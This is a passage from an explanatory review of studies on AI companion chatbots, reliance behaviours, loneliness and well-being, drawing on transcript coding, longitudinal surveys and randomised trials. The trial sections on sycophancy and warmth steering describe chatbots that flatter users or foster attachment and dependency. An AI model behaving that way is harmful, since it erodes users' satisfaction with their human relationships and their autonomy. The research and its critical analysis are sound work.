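| Needs or wants other people less because of it | 5 | 5 | 0 |
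| Keeps returning despite trying to stop | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At least one of these behaviours appears in 63.2% of transcripts (72 transcripts) but in only 9.8% of the users' 12,726 turns, partly because a transcript needs only one such turn to count. If 2% of someone's turns showed one of the behaviours, at random, a 10-turn transcript would have about an 18% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and a 100-turn transcript would have about an 87% chance. The share of transcripts with these behaviours therefore depends heavily on how much of their history people donated.

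The 63.2% also includes people who did nothing worrying. Ruth, for example, shows the table's most frequent behaviour whenever she mentions her mother's illness. Nguyen and colleagues accept that no single behaviour establishes dependence or harm, and pay more attention to behaviours that recur and combine.

A few people account for most of the flagged turns. Five of the 72 transcripts contain 60.7% of them (294, 240, 89, 81 and 51), while the median transcript has four. A count in the table can therefore come mostly from one or two relationships. For example, all 27 expressions of fear about losing the AI came from two transcripts.

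The list of harms has 35 entries. Twenty concern the person's own state, such as sadness or loss of confidence, ten concern a relationship with the AI or another person, and five concern the person's wider social life. An adverse event counted only if it was connected to the AI, so trouble at home that a user merely described to the chatbot did not count. The readers found 117 instances of harm in 12 transcripts (10.5%). Negative emotions were the most common (37), followed by dependency (19) and anger (14).

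Many of these harms are hard to interpret. One man told his companion that his wife had been unfaithful, and it responded by asking for his name. He was furious and heartbroken, and few people would dispute that the reply made him feel worse. But the readers also recorded negative emotions in a woman whose chatbot gave a reply that many safety tests would score highly. It had encouraged her to see a therapist, which reminded her that she couldn't afford one.

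The lists of reliance behaviours and harms also partly overlap. One of the reliance behaviours is depending on the AI for emotional support, and one of the harms is dependency, defined as reliance that is excessive or reduces the person's autonomy or other support. The two appeared together 11 times, but partly because their definitions overlap, so the count is weak evidence that one kind of problem accompanies another.

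The readers found very little harm to people's social lives. They recorded one divorce, but no cases of isolation or exclusion that they could connect to the AI, perhaps because people seldom mention such losses to a chatbot. (The taxonomy does include a harm called displacement, but it means redirecting a feeling from its original target to someone or something else.)

Many of the histories were also too short to show how a relationship developed or whether reliance grew or faded. Of the original 130 donors, 63 had files with usable dates, and their median history covered about two and a half hours. A few people had used their companions for much longer, which raised the mean to 92 days.

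### Language models as detectors

Having several people read thousands of messages takes a long time, so Nguyen and colleagues tested whether language models could do the same job. They used three models that they could run on their own computers: Gemma 4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 4.7. For each behaviour, a model received a definition, some rules for borderline cases and one message from a user, with up to five messages before it and five after. The model then classified the message as showing the behaviour or not. In some tests the researchers also gave the model seven worked examples, and in others they combined the three models' answers by vote.

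The scores in the table combine two measures. *Precision* is the share of flagged messages that really show the behaviour, and *recall* is the share of real cases that the detector finds. The combined score, called F1, is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The best detector for users who let the AI judge their feelings or choices raised no false alarms in the test and missed about one case in eight (precision 1, recall 0.871, F1 0.93). This is encouraging for anyone who wants to notice habits like Owen's.

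Nguyen and colleagues called a detector satisfactory if its F1 was at least 0.70 and the average of its F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers was at least 0.80. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one detector met both thresholds. Most of these behaviours are clearly visible in the wording. For example, if someone writes that nobody else understands them, a language model can recognise this without knowing much about their life.

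The pass rate overstates how well the detectors work, though, because the researchers tried 24 combinations of model and method for each behaviour and reported the best. Only one of the 24 passed for treating the AI as a companion, with a score of exactly 0.70. For relieving loneliness, which had just seven examples, one model scored perfectly with some methods, but 16 of the 24 combinations found no cases. Different combinations might well score best on a new set of conversations.

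The researchers also built the test sets so that one message in five showed the behaviour, which let them compare common behaviours with rare ones. In real conversations, users let the AI judge their feelings or choices in only 87 of the 12,726 turns, or about 1 in 146. With so many more ordinary messages to misread, a detector would have lower precision in real use, so its test score doesn't show what share of its warnings would be right. However, half of the negative examples in the tests showed some other reliance behaviour, which probably made them harder to classify than ordinary messages.

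No detector found any cases of the two remaining behaviours, compulsive return (coming back despite trying to stop) and needing other people less. In nearly every combination, the scores matched those of a detector that always answers "no". The test included only one example of compulsive return and five of needing other people less, too few to show much about whether detection was possible. The human readers had also found compulsive return the hardest behaviour to agree on.

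More examples might not be enough, because the evidence for both behaviours often lies outside the messages the detector reads. The detector saw at most 11 messages at a time, whereas the human readers read whole transcripts. If Owen swore on Sunday that he was finished with the chatbot and came back on Tuesday with a question about dinner, nothing in Tuesday's messages would look compulsive. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using long-term usage data and people's own reports to find compulsive use and lost human contact. Timestamps would show that Owen had come back, but a researcher would have to ask him whether he needs his friends less, and ask again some months later.

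## What happens to users who are followed for months?

Researchers who question the same people more than once can see whether loneliness or chatbot use came first, which a single survey like the one of Character.AI users can't show.

Suppose three people rate their loneliness from 0 to 10 in January and again in May. Each time, they also count how many evenings a week they spend talking to a chatbot.

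| | Loneliness, January | Evenings, January | Loneliness, May | Evenings, May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Maya | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Joan | 8 | 2 | 8 | 4 |

Ben and Maya were equally lonely in January, but Maya used the chatbot more and was lonelier by May, as we would expect if use led to loneliness. Ben and Joan used it equally in January, but Joan was lonelier and had doubled her use by May, as we would expect if loneliness led to use. With hundreds of people, researchers can make both comparisons by fitting two equations:

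later loneliness = a + b × earlier loneliness + c × earlier use

later use = d + e × earlier use + f × earlier loneliness

In the example, c is (6 − 4) / (6 − 2) = 0.5, or half a point of extra loneliness for each evening of use. In the other direction, f is (4 − 2) / (8 − 4) = 0.5, or half an evening of extra use for each point of loneliness. Either number could be zero without the other being zero.

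Even a clear result wouldn't prove that heavy use causes loneliness. Suppose Owen quarreled with his friends in March and downloaded the app in May, but only began to feel lonely over the summer, as his friends stopped inviting him out. Surveys in May and September would show heavy use followed by loneliness, although the quarrel caused both. Adjusting for his loneliness in May wouldn't help, because he wasn't lonely yet. Surveys four months apart will also miss short-lived effects, such as a chatbot cheering someone up for an evening.

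### Two measures of loneliness that disagree

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) tested both directions by surveying adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. In *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, Hedrih (2026) reports that 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys and 466 completed three. At each survey, between 26% and 30% had used chatbots for social purposes in the previous four months. These purposes included asking for advice on life decisions, so Owen's questions about his sister would count even if he never talked to the chatbot for company.

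The researchers assessed loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt and a broader measure of social connection.

| Measure | Did loneliness predict later chatbot use? | Did chatbot use predict later loneliness? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes | Yes |
| Social connection (broader measure) | Yes | Not detectably |

Dunn explains the disagreement in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Feelings of isolation come and go, but people's sense of how connected they are is more like a stable self-image, and a few months of chatbot use would hardly change it. Dunn adds that a conversation can feel good at the time and still be bad for someone in the long run.

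This is plausible, but a single question can also create a false effect. Suppose Maya's loneliness is usually 6, but she had a good week in January and answered 4. Her 6 in May would look like a rise, although she had only returned to normal. Because lonely people tend to use chatbots more, a heavy user who answers 4 is more likely to be having an unusually good week than a light user who gives the same answer. Heavy use would then seem to predict growing loneliness even if it had no effect. One good week has less influence on a broader measure, and the effect did not appear on the broader measure.

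A third possibility is that chatbots help some people and harm others, so the average barely changes. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a shorter study with three surveys, tests a model of this sort, in which support from a chatbot can reduce loneliness directly but can also make students more anxious about talking to people, and so lonelier later.

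Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. Their conclusion that lonely people turn to chatbots is the safer of the two because it holds on both measures. They also asked about major events such as moving house, a breakup or becoming a parent. Hedrih reports that people did not use chatbots more after such events, so those events are less likely to explain the results. A slow estrangement from friends, like Owen's, might not have counted as an event.

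### How a role changes

Folk and Dunn measured how often people used chatbots socially, which doesn't show whether the chatbot's role changed. The best source on that is *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a follow-up by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, who also ran the earlier survey of 1,131 Character.AI users. They surveyed 1,182 users between September 2024 and September 2025, and 439 of them answered again after an average of 12 months. By then 108 had stopped using the app. The other 331 described their relationship with its characters in a few keywords both times.

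Among those 331, the number whose keywords suggested companionship rose from 173 (52%) to 217 (66%), and the number who described more than one type of use rose from 153 to 180. Narrower labels changed much less. "Supportive companion" went from 40.2% to 42.3%, "tool, assistant, and system" fell from 43.8% to 40.5%, and romantic or intimate partners went from 3.3% to 3.6%. Many people may have started using the app for company in addition to their existing uses, but few seem to have gone from seeing it as a tool to seeing it as a romantic partner. These totals show only net change, so if 20 people began to see their chatbot as a companion while 15 others stopped, the total would rise by five.

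People who used the app more intensely at the start were more likely to be using it for company a year later. Each additional standard deviation of initial intensity was associated with companionship use 0.32 standard deviations higher (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average). The analysis controlled for whether companionship had been their main purpose at the start, how much they confided in the characters, and background factors such as age. This fits the idea that a system's role can grow out of habit, as when someone starts using the app for stories and comes to use it for companionship.

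This result is less certain because the question changed. At the start, people picked one main purpose, but a year later they rated how much they used the app for each purpose. Someone who first chose entertainment might already have been using the app for company too, and intensity might have reflected that existing use. The keyword question, which didn't change, gives a smaller but still clear figure of 0.20.

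Zhang and colleagues also report the reverse, that people who came for companionship went on to use the app more intensely. The link is clear for people who chose companionship as their main purpose, but practically zero (0.03) when the researchers identified companionship from keywords. The evidence that intense use leads to companionship use is therefore stronger than the evidence that each leads to the other.

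Intensity also predicted who would keep using the app. Each additional standard deviation of intensity went with nearly twice the odds of staying, enough to raise a 75% chance to about 86%. Among equally intense users, coming for companionship rather than fun made no detectable difference to whether someone left within the year.

*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) took weekly measurements, which can catch changes that two surveys a year apart miss. The researchers surveyed 303 users of Replika and Character.AI about their own companions, then invited those with more than a month of chat records to try a new chatbot that had no invented personality but remembered earlier sessions. Participants talked to it once a week for four weeks. In the first week 110 people took part, and in the last week 84 did.

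After the first session, participants' attachment to the new chatbot was 0.30 points lower than their attachment to their own companion, on a seven-point scale. The gap grew to 0.79 in the second week, then shrank to 0.37 and then 0.24. Sixteen of the 22 measures followed a similar curve. A researcher who measured only the first two weeks would have concluded that people were losing interest, while one who measured only the first and last weeks would have seen almost no change.

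The recovery may look stronger than it was, because people who engaged less with the new chatbot were more likely to drop out. Participants' existing expectations also seem to have shaped their ratings of the new chatbot, since their ratings of their own companion strongly predicted them, though some of this may reflect a habit of answering questionnaires in a certain way. In the fourth week, participants still rated the intensity of their relationship with the new chatbot 0.81 points lower than with their own companion. Hwang and colleagues project that most of the converging measures would match after five to eight sessions, but this extends a curve well beyond the four weeks of data.

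Interviews give some evidence of what happens over longer periods. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 users of companion apps and sorted their accounts into three stages, adapted from a model of human relationships. People first tried a companion out of curiosity or loneliness, then personalised it and confided in it more, and some came to feel that losing it would be very hard.

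One young woman credited Replika with teaching her not to rush decisions, but she also no longer saw the need for friends. When she tried to put people first, she said, "I end up just being in bed alone", chatting with Replika. Replika had apparently become both a useful adviser and a replacement for other people. However, she described these changes from memory in a single interview. Yuan and colleagues also recruited only current users, which may be why their stages describe people growing closer to a chatbot but not leaving one.

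### Well-being a year later

In the first Character.AI survey, intense users reported higher well-being than others. In the follow-up a year later, Zhang and colleagues found a small, indirect link in the opposite direction. Intense users tended to remain intense users, and people who were using the app intensely at the second survey reported somewhat lower well-being than their earlier answers would predict. After allowing for earlier well-being and current use, the researchers detected no direct link between initial intensity of use and later well-being.

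To estimate an indirect link, researchers multiply the strengths of its two steps. The result was −0.03 for intensity and −0.02 each for self-disclosure and companionship use (as identified from keywords). A person whose initial intensity was one standard deviation higher would therefore be expected to have well-being 0.03 standard deviations lower by this route, which is at most about a twentieth of a point on the study's seven-point scale. That difference is too small to notice in a friend, but an average this small could include a few people who were much worse off.

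Zhang and colleagues then tested whether less time with other people might explain the lower well-being. At the second survey, people who used the app more intensely spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (0.14). Multiplying the two gives the part of the link that contact explains, about −0.02. The remaining direct link was larger, at −0.06, though not statistically distinguishable from zero. The paper concludes that lower contact mainly explains the link between chatbot use and well-being, but by these estimates it accounts for between a quarter and a third of the total.

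A more serious problem is that the researchers asked about in-person contact only at the second survey, along with current use and well-being. This part of the longitudinal study is therefore a snapshot. People who felt low may have avoided company and opened the app instead. The researchers also don't know how much contact people had a year earlier, so a man who has worked alone from home for ten years would look the same as one who stopped seeing his friends in the spring. An experiment that randomly assigned people to use the chatbot more or less could separate these explanations better.

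Zhang and colleagues partly addressed the timing by simulating how much people might have used the app between the surveys. The link between use and lower well-being remained throughout, but it weakened as they gave more weight to use at the start. Recent use may matter more than use a year earlier, but the same pattern would appear if unhappiness were causing people's current use.

Dropout makes the results even harder to interpret, since 743 of the original 1,182 people never returned. Most of them were lost because nearly 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, where the researchers had recruited them. But the people who returned had used the app less intensely at the start, had reported lower well-being, and were more often single than those who dropped out. The study therefore tended to lose intense users and contented users, two groups that overlapped in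 the first survey, so any heavy users who were doing well were among those most likely to be missing.

The researchers adjusted for this by estimating how likely each person was to return. This adjustment can account for factors they measured, such as intensity or relationship status, but can't reliably account for unmeasured ones, such as a new baby or a new job. Dropout also makes simple comparisons misleading. Average agreement with "I am satisfied with my life" fell from 4.99 to 4.41 between the surveys, but the first figure comes from all 1,182 people and the second from only the 439 who returned, so much of the fall could be due to who dropped out.

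### Before and after joining a Replika forum

Yuan and colleagues used public Reddit posts, so they didn't have to recontact anyone. They found people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" in the app's main forum, and collected everything these people had posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post or comment in a Replika forum. After matching, the sample contained 1,984 Replika users.

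The researchers compared Replika users with three groups: 5,849 people who posted in forums about general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, 5,657 who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and 6,770 who posted in forums about films or cute animals and not about AI. They matched people on how often they posted, the words they used, and signs of distress in their earlier posts, then compared how the groups changed over time. If the share of posts expressing loneliness rose from 1% to 2% among Replika users and from 1% to 1.4% in a comparison group, the estimated effect would be (2 − 1) − (1.4 − 1) = 0.6 percentage points.

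Automated classifiers detected more language suggesting loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts among Replika users after the starting date, relative to all three groups.

| Kind of language | Compared with assistant users | Compared with voice-assistant users | Compared with people who did not post about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 points | +0.58 points | +0.44 points |
| Depression | +1.28 points | +1.83 points | +1.67 points |
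| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 points | +0.95 points | +0.61 points |

Replika users also wrote more about other people, which the researchers count as a possible benefit. The changes in distress are small in absolute terms but worrying because they include changes in suicidal thoughts.

The comparison with ChatGPT users is especially useful because it makes a general interest in chatbots an unlikely explanation. But the starting date is someone's first post in a Replika forum, which may be months after they began using the app. The forum itself may also have changed what people wrote. Someone who joins a community where others discuss their loneliness has a new place to mention their own, which few people would do when asking for technical help with Alexa.

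Matching also can't account for a crisis that begins around the time someone starts using the app. According to *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, a news article from HIIT, the Finnish institute that supported the research, interviewees often turned to companions during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship. Someone whose marriage ended in June might download Replika in July and write sadder posts all autumn, but would have done so without the app too. Two people with identical posts up to May would be considered a good match, even if only one of them was about to divorce.

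### Beyond a year

None of these studies followed people for longer than about a year on average, and even studies of this length are unusual. RC Trust's *Only time will tell* (2026) introduces a review by Yulu Pi and Rosco Hunter of longitudinal research on AI companions, and notes that most research on the companions' effects looks at a single point in time.

A single survey of current users leaves out everyone who has quit. If Zhang and colleagues had recruited only current users for their second survey, they would have missed the 108 people who had stopped, and would have had no chance to learn whether people quit because they feel better, feel worse or are bored.

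A study that follows people for a year can also miss the beginning of their use. About half of the Character.AI participants had already used the app for more than a year at the first survey. By then, its role in their lives had probably taken shape, and some people it suited badly would already have stopped using it. Hwang and colleagues observed people from their first conversation with a new chatbot, but all the participants had used another companion before.

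Changes to the chatbots will complicate longer studies. Zhang and colleagues could not find out whether Character.AI had altered its models or rules during their study, so they can't rule out that some users changed their habits because the characters had changed. Over five years, a participant might use several products and many versions of each.

Measuring more often would help even within a year. Zhang and colleagues suggest three or more surveys, brief questions during daily life, or continuous records of use. Monthly questions from January could show whether Owen stopped seeing his friends before or after he downloaded the app. Two surveys a year apart, starting that January, would show only that both had happened.

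## What do experiments show about cause?

Monthly surveys could show whether Owen lost touch with his friends before or after he downloaded the app, but not whether the app was the cause. He chose when to download it and how much to use it, and people who make those choices may differ from everyone else in ways that surveys don't measure. In a *randomised trial*, researchers assign the chatbot at random. If they toss a coin for each of 1,000 people, those who have just quarrelled with their friends will be about equally common in the group that gets the chatbot and the group that doesn't. If the groups then differ by more than luck would explain, the chatbot probably caused the difference.

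A trial can only show the effect of what the researchers vary. If every participant gets a chatbot and only the format, voice or text, is randomly assigned, the results can't show whether people would be better off without one. Several of the largest trials so far mainly compare one chatbot with another.

### Voice, text and topic

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more engaging one, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They detected no significant effect of these conditions on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. But people who chose to use the chatbot more tended to have worse outcomes, whichever condition they were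 in.

Participants chose how many minutes to use ChatGPT, so the link with heavy use, like one found in a survey, may not be causal. An event during the trial, such as a flatmate moving out, could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to ChatGPT. Participants also averaged only a little over five minutes a day, so it is hard to believe that the chatbot replaced much of their time with friends. To find out what heavy use does, researchers would have to assign the minutes at random as well.

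The trial had no group without a chatbot either. According to the paper's first version, participants were on average less lonely at the end than at the start, but that might have happened without one.

In March 2025, OpenAI, whose staff worked on the trial with the MIT Media Lab, announced that voice modes were associated with better well-being when people used them briefly and worse outcomes when they used them for long periods each day. Engadget's *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT*, from the same month, began by saying that "higher chatbot usage translates to higher loneliness", which makes a correlation sound like a cause. *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, a press article on the lab's website also from that month, was more careful and reported that Fang was wary of people concluding that more use would necessarily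 cause harm. The revised paper, from October 2025, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, so the claims about voice no longer have much support.

### How strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship

Hannah Rose Kirk, who led the paper on socioaffective alignment, has since tested part of its argument. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied how strongly they steered a chatbot toward befriending its users.

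A language model turns text into long lists of numbers. The researchers trained an extra list, called a *steering vector*, to add to the model's own numbers. Adding it made the model joke, claim to have feelings and show personal interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model formal and distant. Adding half the vector gave a milder effect. They used five strengths, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), with 0 leaving the model unchanged. A user can sometimes get a model to ignore a written instruction to be friendly, but the vector is much harder to override.

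In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomized whether they discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model had access to their earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and returned a month later.

The researchers were looking for a pattern known from studies of addiction, in which *wanting* (the drive to continue an activity) no longer matches *liking* (the pleasure someone gets from it). The two normally rise and fall together, but a smoker may want the twentieth cigarette of the day far more than they enjoy it.

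The table compares people who had a warm version (+0.5 or +1) with those who had a cold one (−0.5 or −1).

| Rating, on a 100-point scale | Warm minus cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | Advantage shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not detectable) | No detectable change in the difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warmer versions |
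| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warmer versions |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only at the start and end |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | No detectable change after the first week |

As the researchers had predicted, people came to enjoy the warm versions less but felt sadder at parting. They also came to like the cold versions more, which explains about half of why the gap in how engaging the two kinds seemed got smaller. A company that chose between models based on a first conversation would therefore overestimate how much people would keep preferring the friendlier one.

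The evidence for wanting is weaker than the evidence for liking. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may have been more a reaction to the ending than a need that had built up over the month. Kirk and colleagues also tried to observe wanting directly by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI on the last day. About 44% did, but people with warm versions were not detectably more likely to do so than people with cold ones. A surprising number of people said goodbye to the coldest version, and nearly 16% of them felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

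Kirk and colleagues then sorted individuals by how their ratings had changed. Liking and wanting both rose in 45% of people. In 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers describe as a signal of dependency forming. About a quarter of people would have shown this pattern if each rating had moved up or down at random, so the comparison between versions is better evidence. The pattern was about four percentage points more common with a warm version than with a cold one, or one extra person in every 23. It was about nine points more common, or one extra person in every 11, among people who had a warm version and discussed personal matters than among people who had a cold version and discussed politics.

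Attachment rose with warmth only up to a point. Sadness at parting, the wish for future companionship and the tendency to see the AI as a friend all peaked at a strength of +0.5, and the warmest version put people off. To see where commercial products stood, the researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model behaved like their own at about +0.28, and models were becoming warmer over time. Their own model, Llama 3.1, was far less capable than the best commercial ones even then. A better model might act like a close friend without seeming false, and attachment would then peak at a higher strength.

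An AI's warm manner made no detectable difference to people's mental health or social lives over four weeks. The estimated effect on emotional health, a score combining depression, anxiety and general well-being, was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. The trial therefore gives fairly good grounds for ruling out any sizeable average benefit or harm over that period, but it doesn't rule out serious harm to a few people.

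What people talked about did make a small difference. Those who discussed personal matters ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed politics. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the politics group had improved, while the personal group had stayed about the same. Talking to the AI about one's problems may therefore have been more a missed chance to improve than a source of harm. But people were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so this last comparison is less reliable than the others.

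The largest effect in the table, the shift in people's view of the system from tool towards friend, matters most for judging a system by its role. A change in the chatbot's tone alone caused this shift, though companies often treat tone as a matter of style. On average, people still saw the chatbot as more of a tool than a friend. A person's view of a system is also only part of its role, and Owen might well call his chatbot a tool.

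### Flattery and memory

A chatbot can also win people over by agreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments that tested this. In the paper, *sycophantic* means actively affirming the user's views and reasoning.

In the longest experiment, 1,364 American adults used a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or no chatbot, for three weeks. Chatbot users had 12 conversations about personal topics. The researchers chose topics where agreement could do damage, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

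By the end, people with the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family. They also rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference of 0.2 standard deviations is small but larger than most of the effects in these trials. The sycophantic group didn't spend less time with other people. People in the neutral group felt better understood by the humans in their lives than by the chatbot, with a gap of 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group.

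Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that being understood without effort raises the standard by which people judge their friends. A shorter experiment with 592 people supports this. After one conversation with the sycophantic version, participants expected it to take more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand the same problem, and they felt less need to discuss it further. If Owen's chatbot always takes his side, his sister may start to seem like hard work just because she asks what the other person said.

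One rival explanation is that a chatbot makes the other person in a quarrel look worse by taking the user's side. The researchers tested this separately on 1,099 people and found that one sycophantic conversation did not make them blame the other person more. Repeated conversations might still do so.

The trial doesn't show that the sycophantic chatbot left people less satisfied socially than no chatbot would have, because the group without a chatbot didn't take the weekly surveys that measured social satisfaction. The neutral version might have raised satisfaction a little while the sycophantic one didn't change it. Comparing the two versions is still the right comparison for deciding which chatbot a company should release.

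Users may choose the sycophantic version anyway. In the last experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than people who preferred another version to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

Whether a chatbot remembers people has mattered less in experiments than whether it agrees with them. *Tailored to you* reports a five-day trial at Google DeepMind in which 992 people discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version remembered the previous days' conversations, another had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the person. Participants felt closer to the chatbot with each session, at about the same rate in all three groups. In the trial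 by Kirk and colleagues, access to earlier conversations also had little effect on most outcomes, although people noticed it and saw the AI as slightly more of a friend.

Personalisation may have more effect on whom people ask for advice. After five days, people whose chatbot had no information about them or had a memory were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than before. People whose chatbot had a questionnaire profile remained about as comfortable asking friends and experts. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that recites stored facts seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to substitute it for a friend. This is a guess, and because the trial had no group without a chatbot, the decline in the other two groups may have had another cause. For example, thinking about difficult relationships for five days could make people more reluctant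 to talk about them.

### Giving people a chatbot

Two smaller trials compared using a chatbot with doing something else. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. The 155 who finished the study did their activity on more than six days a week. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a score based on questions about belonging and satisfaction with their social life), or in how much they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

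The trial was too small to rule out modest effects. With n people in each group, a trial that compares the groups' final scores has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about

2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations.

With 77 people in each group, the smallest difference the trial could reliably detect is about 0.45. Detecting a difference of 0.10 equally reliably would take nearly 1,600 people per group. So the result is evidence against a large effect from ten minutes a day with Replika, but it is compatible with effects as big as any in the larger trials.

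After one week and again after two, the Replika users did agree more strongly than the word-game players that they wanted someone to talk to, averaging about 1.95 on a five-point scale compared with about 1.5. By day 21 the difference was no longer detectable. If the finding is real, it counts against the idea that a chatbot satisfies the need for other people, at least for new users. Perhaps the daily chats reminded them of the company they were missing.

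Guingrich and Graziano put more weight on *anthropomorphism*, or attributing human qualities to things. Replika users who did this more also reported that the chatbot had affected their relationships more, mostly for the better. But the researchers did not assign people to see Replika as human, so this is only a correlation. The same people showed no corresponding change in social health. Some participants even attributed mental states to the word games, and those who did so more also tended to think the games had affected their relationships. Part of the correlation may therefore come from some people's tendency to give high ratings in general.

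In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026), 296 first-year university students spent two weeks either texting a chatbot called Sam every day, texting another first-year student chosen at random, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. The researchers designed Sam to be an ideal supportive friend that listened, validated feelings and checked in.

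Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Sam reduced loneliness no more than the journal did, although students were in a less negative mood after talking to it, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that Sam's messages contained more empathy than the human partners' did, and that the two groups exchanged similar numbers of messages. But students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards a fellow student. Li and colleagues suspect that people also need to give support to feel less lonely. A human partner can also invite someone to a study group, and a third of the students in pairs exchanged contact details at the end.

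A grader who compared the transcripts would probably have given Sam the higher score.

The student pairs met briefly in person before they began texting, an advantage that Sam lacked. Most of the students were also not very lonely to begin with. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, points out that students have plenty of chances to meet people and that a chatbot might do more for someone isolated, such as an elderly person living alone.

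The trial shows why it matters what a chatbot replaces. A student who talked to Sam for two weeks instead of writing a sentence in a journal lost nothing and felt happier on a few evenings. But if Sam took the place of texting a classmate, the student missed out on becoming less lonely and possibly on making a new friend.

### Taking AI away

Using an unfamiliar app for ten minutes a day may have little in common with a two-year habit. To study established users, researchers can take away the AI they already use. Zhao, Wang and colleagues did this between May and July 2026 with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026). They randomly assigned each person to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT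 histories for messages sent from other devices. Dora Zhao also worked on the studies of Character.AI users.

About 84% of these people said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity. Relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations, so most of them were probably not looking for company.

The two-week group nevertheless became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations. An effect of that size would make the average person in the two-week group less lonely than about 54% of the one-day group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The two-week group also saw people in person more often (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt they had more social support (by 0.10). In daily surveys, they reported contact with more people than the one-day group did, and the gap widened over the two weeks. They didn't spend detectably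 less time working, and neither their emotional state nor their broader well-being changed detectably.

This is the best causal evidence so far of displacement. If removing AI leads people to see others more, AI had apparently been taking the place of some of that contact. Some participants said they asked relatives for recipes, or talked through ideas with colleagues, when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. But only 7.7% of the written answers mentioned turning to people in this way, and a further 9.2% mentioned free time or fewer distractions. About 42% described little or no change in their social lives.

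It is less certain that the extra contact made people less lonely. People who were socialising more and enjoying it more after one week tended to be less lonely at the end, but the researchers had assigned only the break from AI. Someone already starting to feel less lonely might have gone out more for that reason.

Two results bear on what makes AI hard to replace. Loneliness fell more among people who had held their ChatGPT accounts for longer, but the drop did not vary with how many minutes a day they used AI. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time. A person might spend only a few minutes a day with ChatGPT and still ask it everything they once asked a colleague. These results fit the idea that total use is a poor guide to a system's role. But early sign-up wasn't randomly assigned, and people who signed up early probably differ from later users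 in other ways.

Two weeks after the trial, the people who had taken the long break were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. They also said they were using AI less, but the usage data some of them shared showed no clear difference between the groups.

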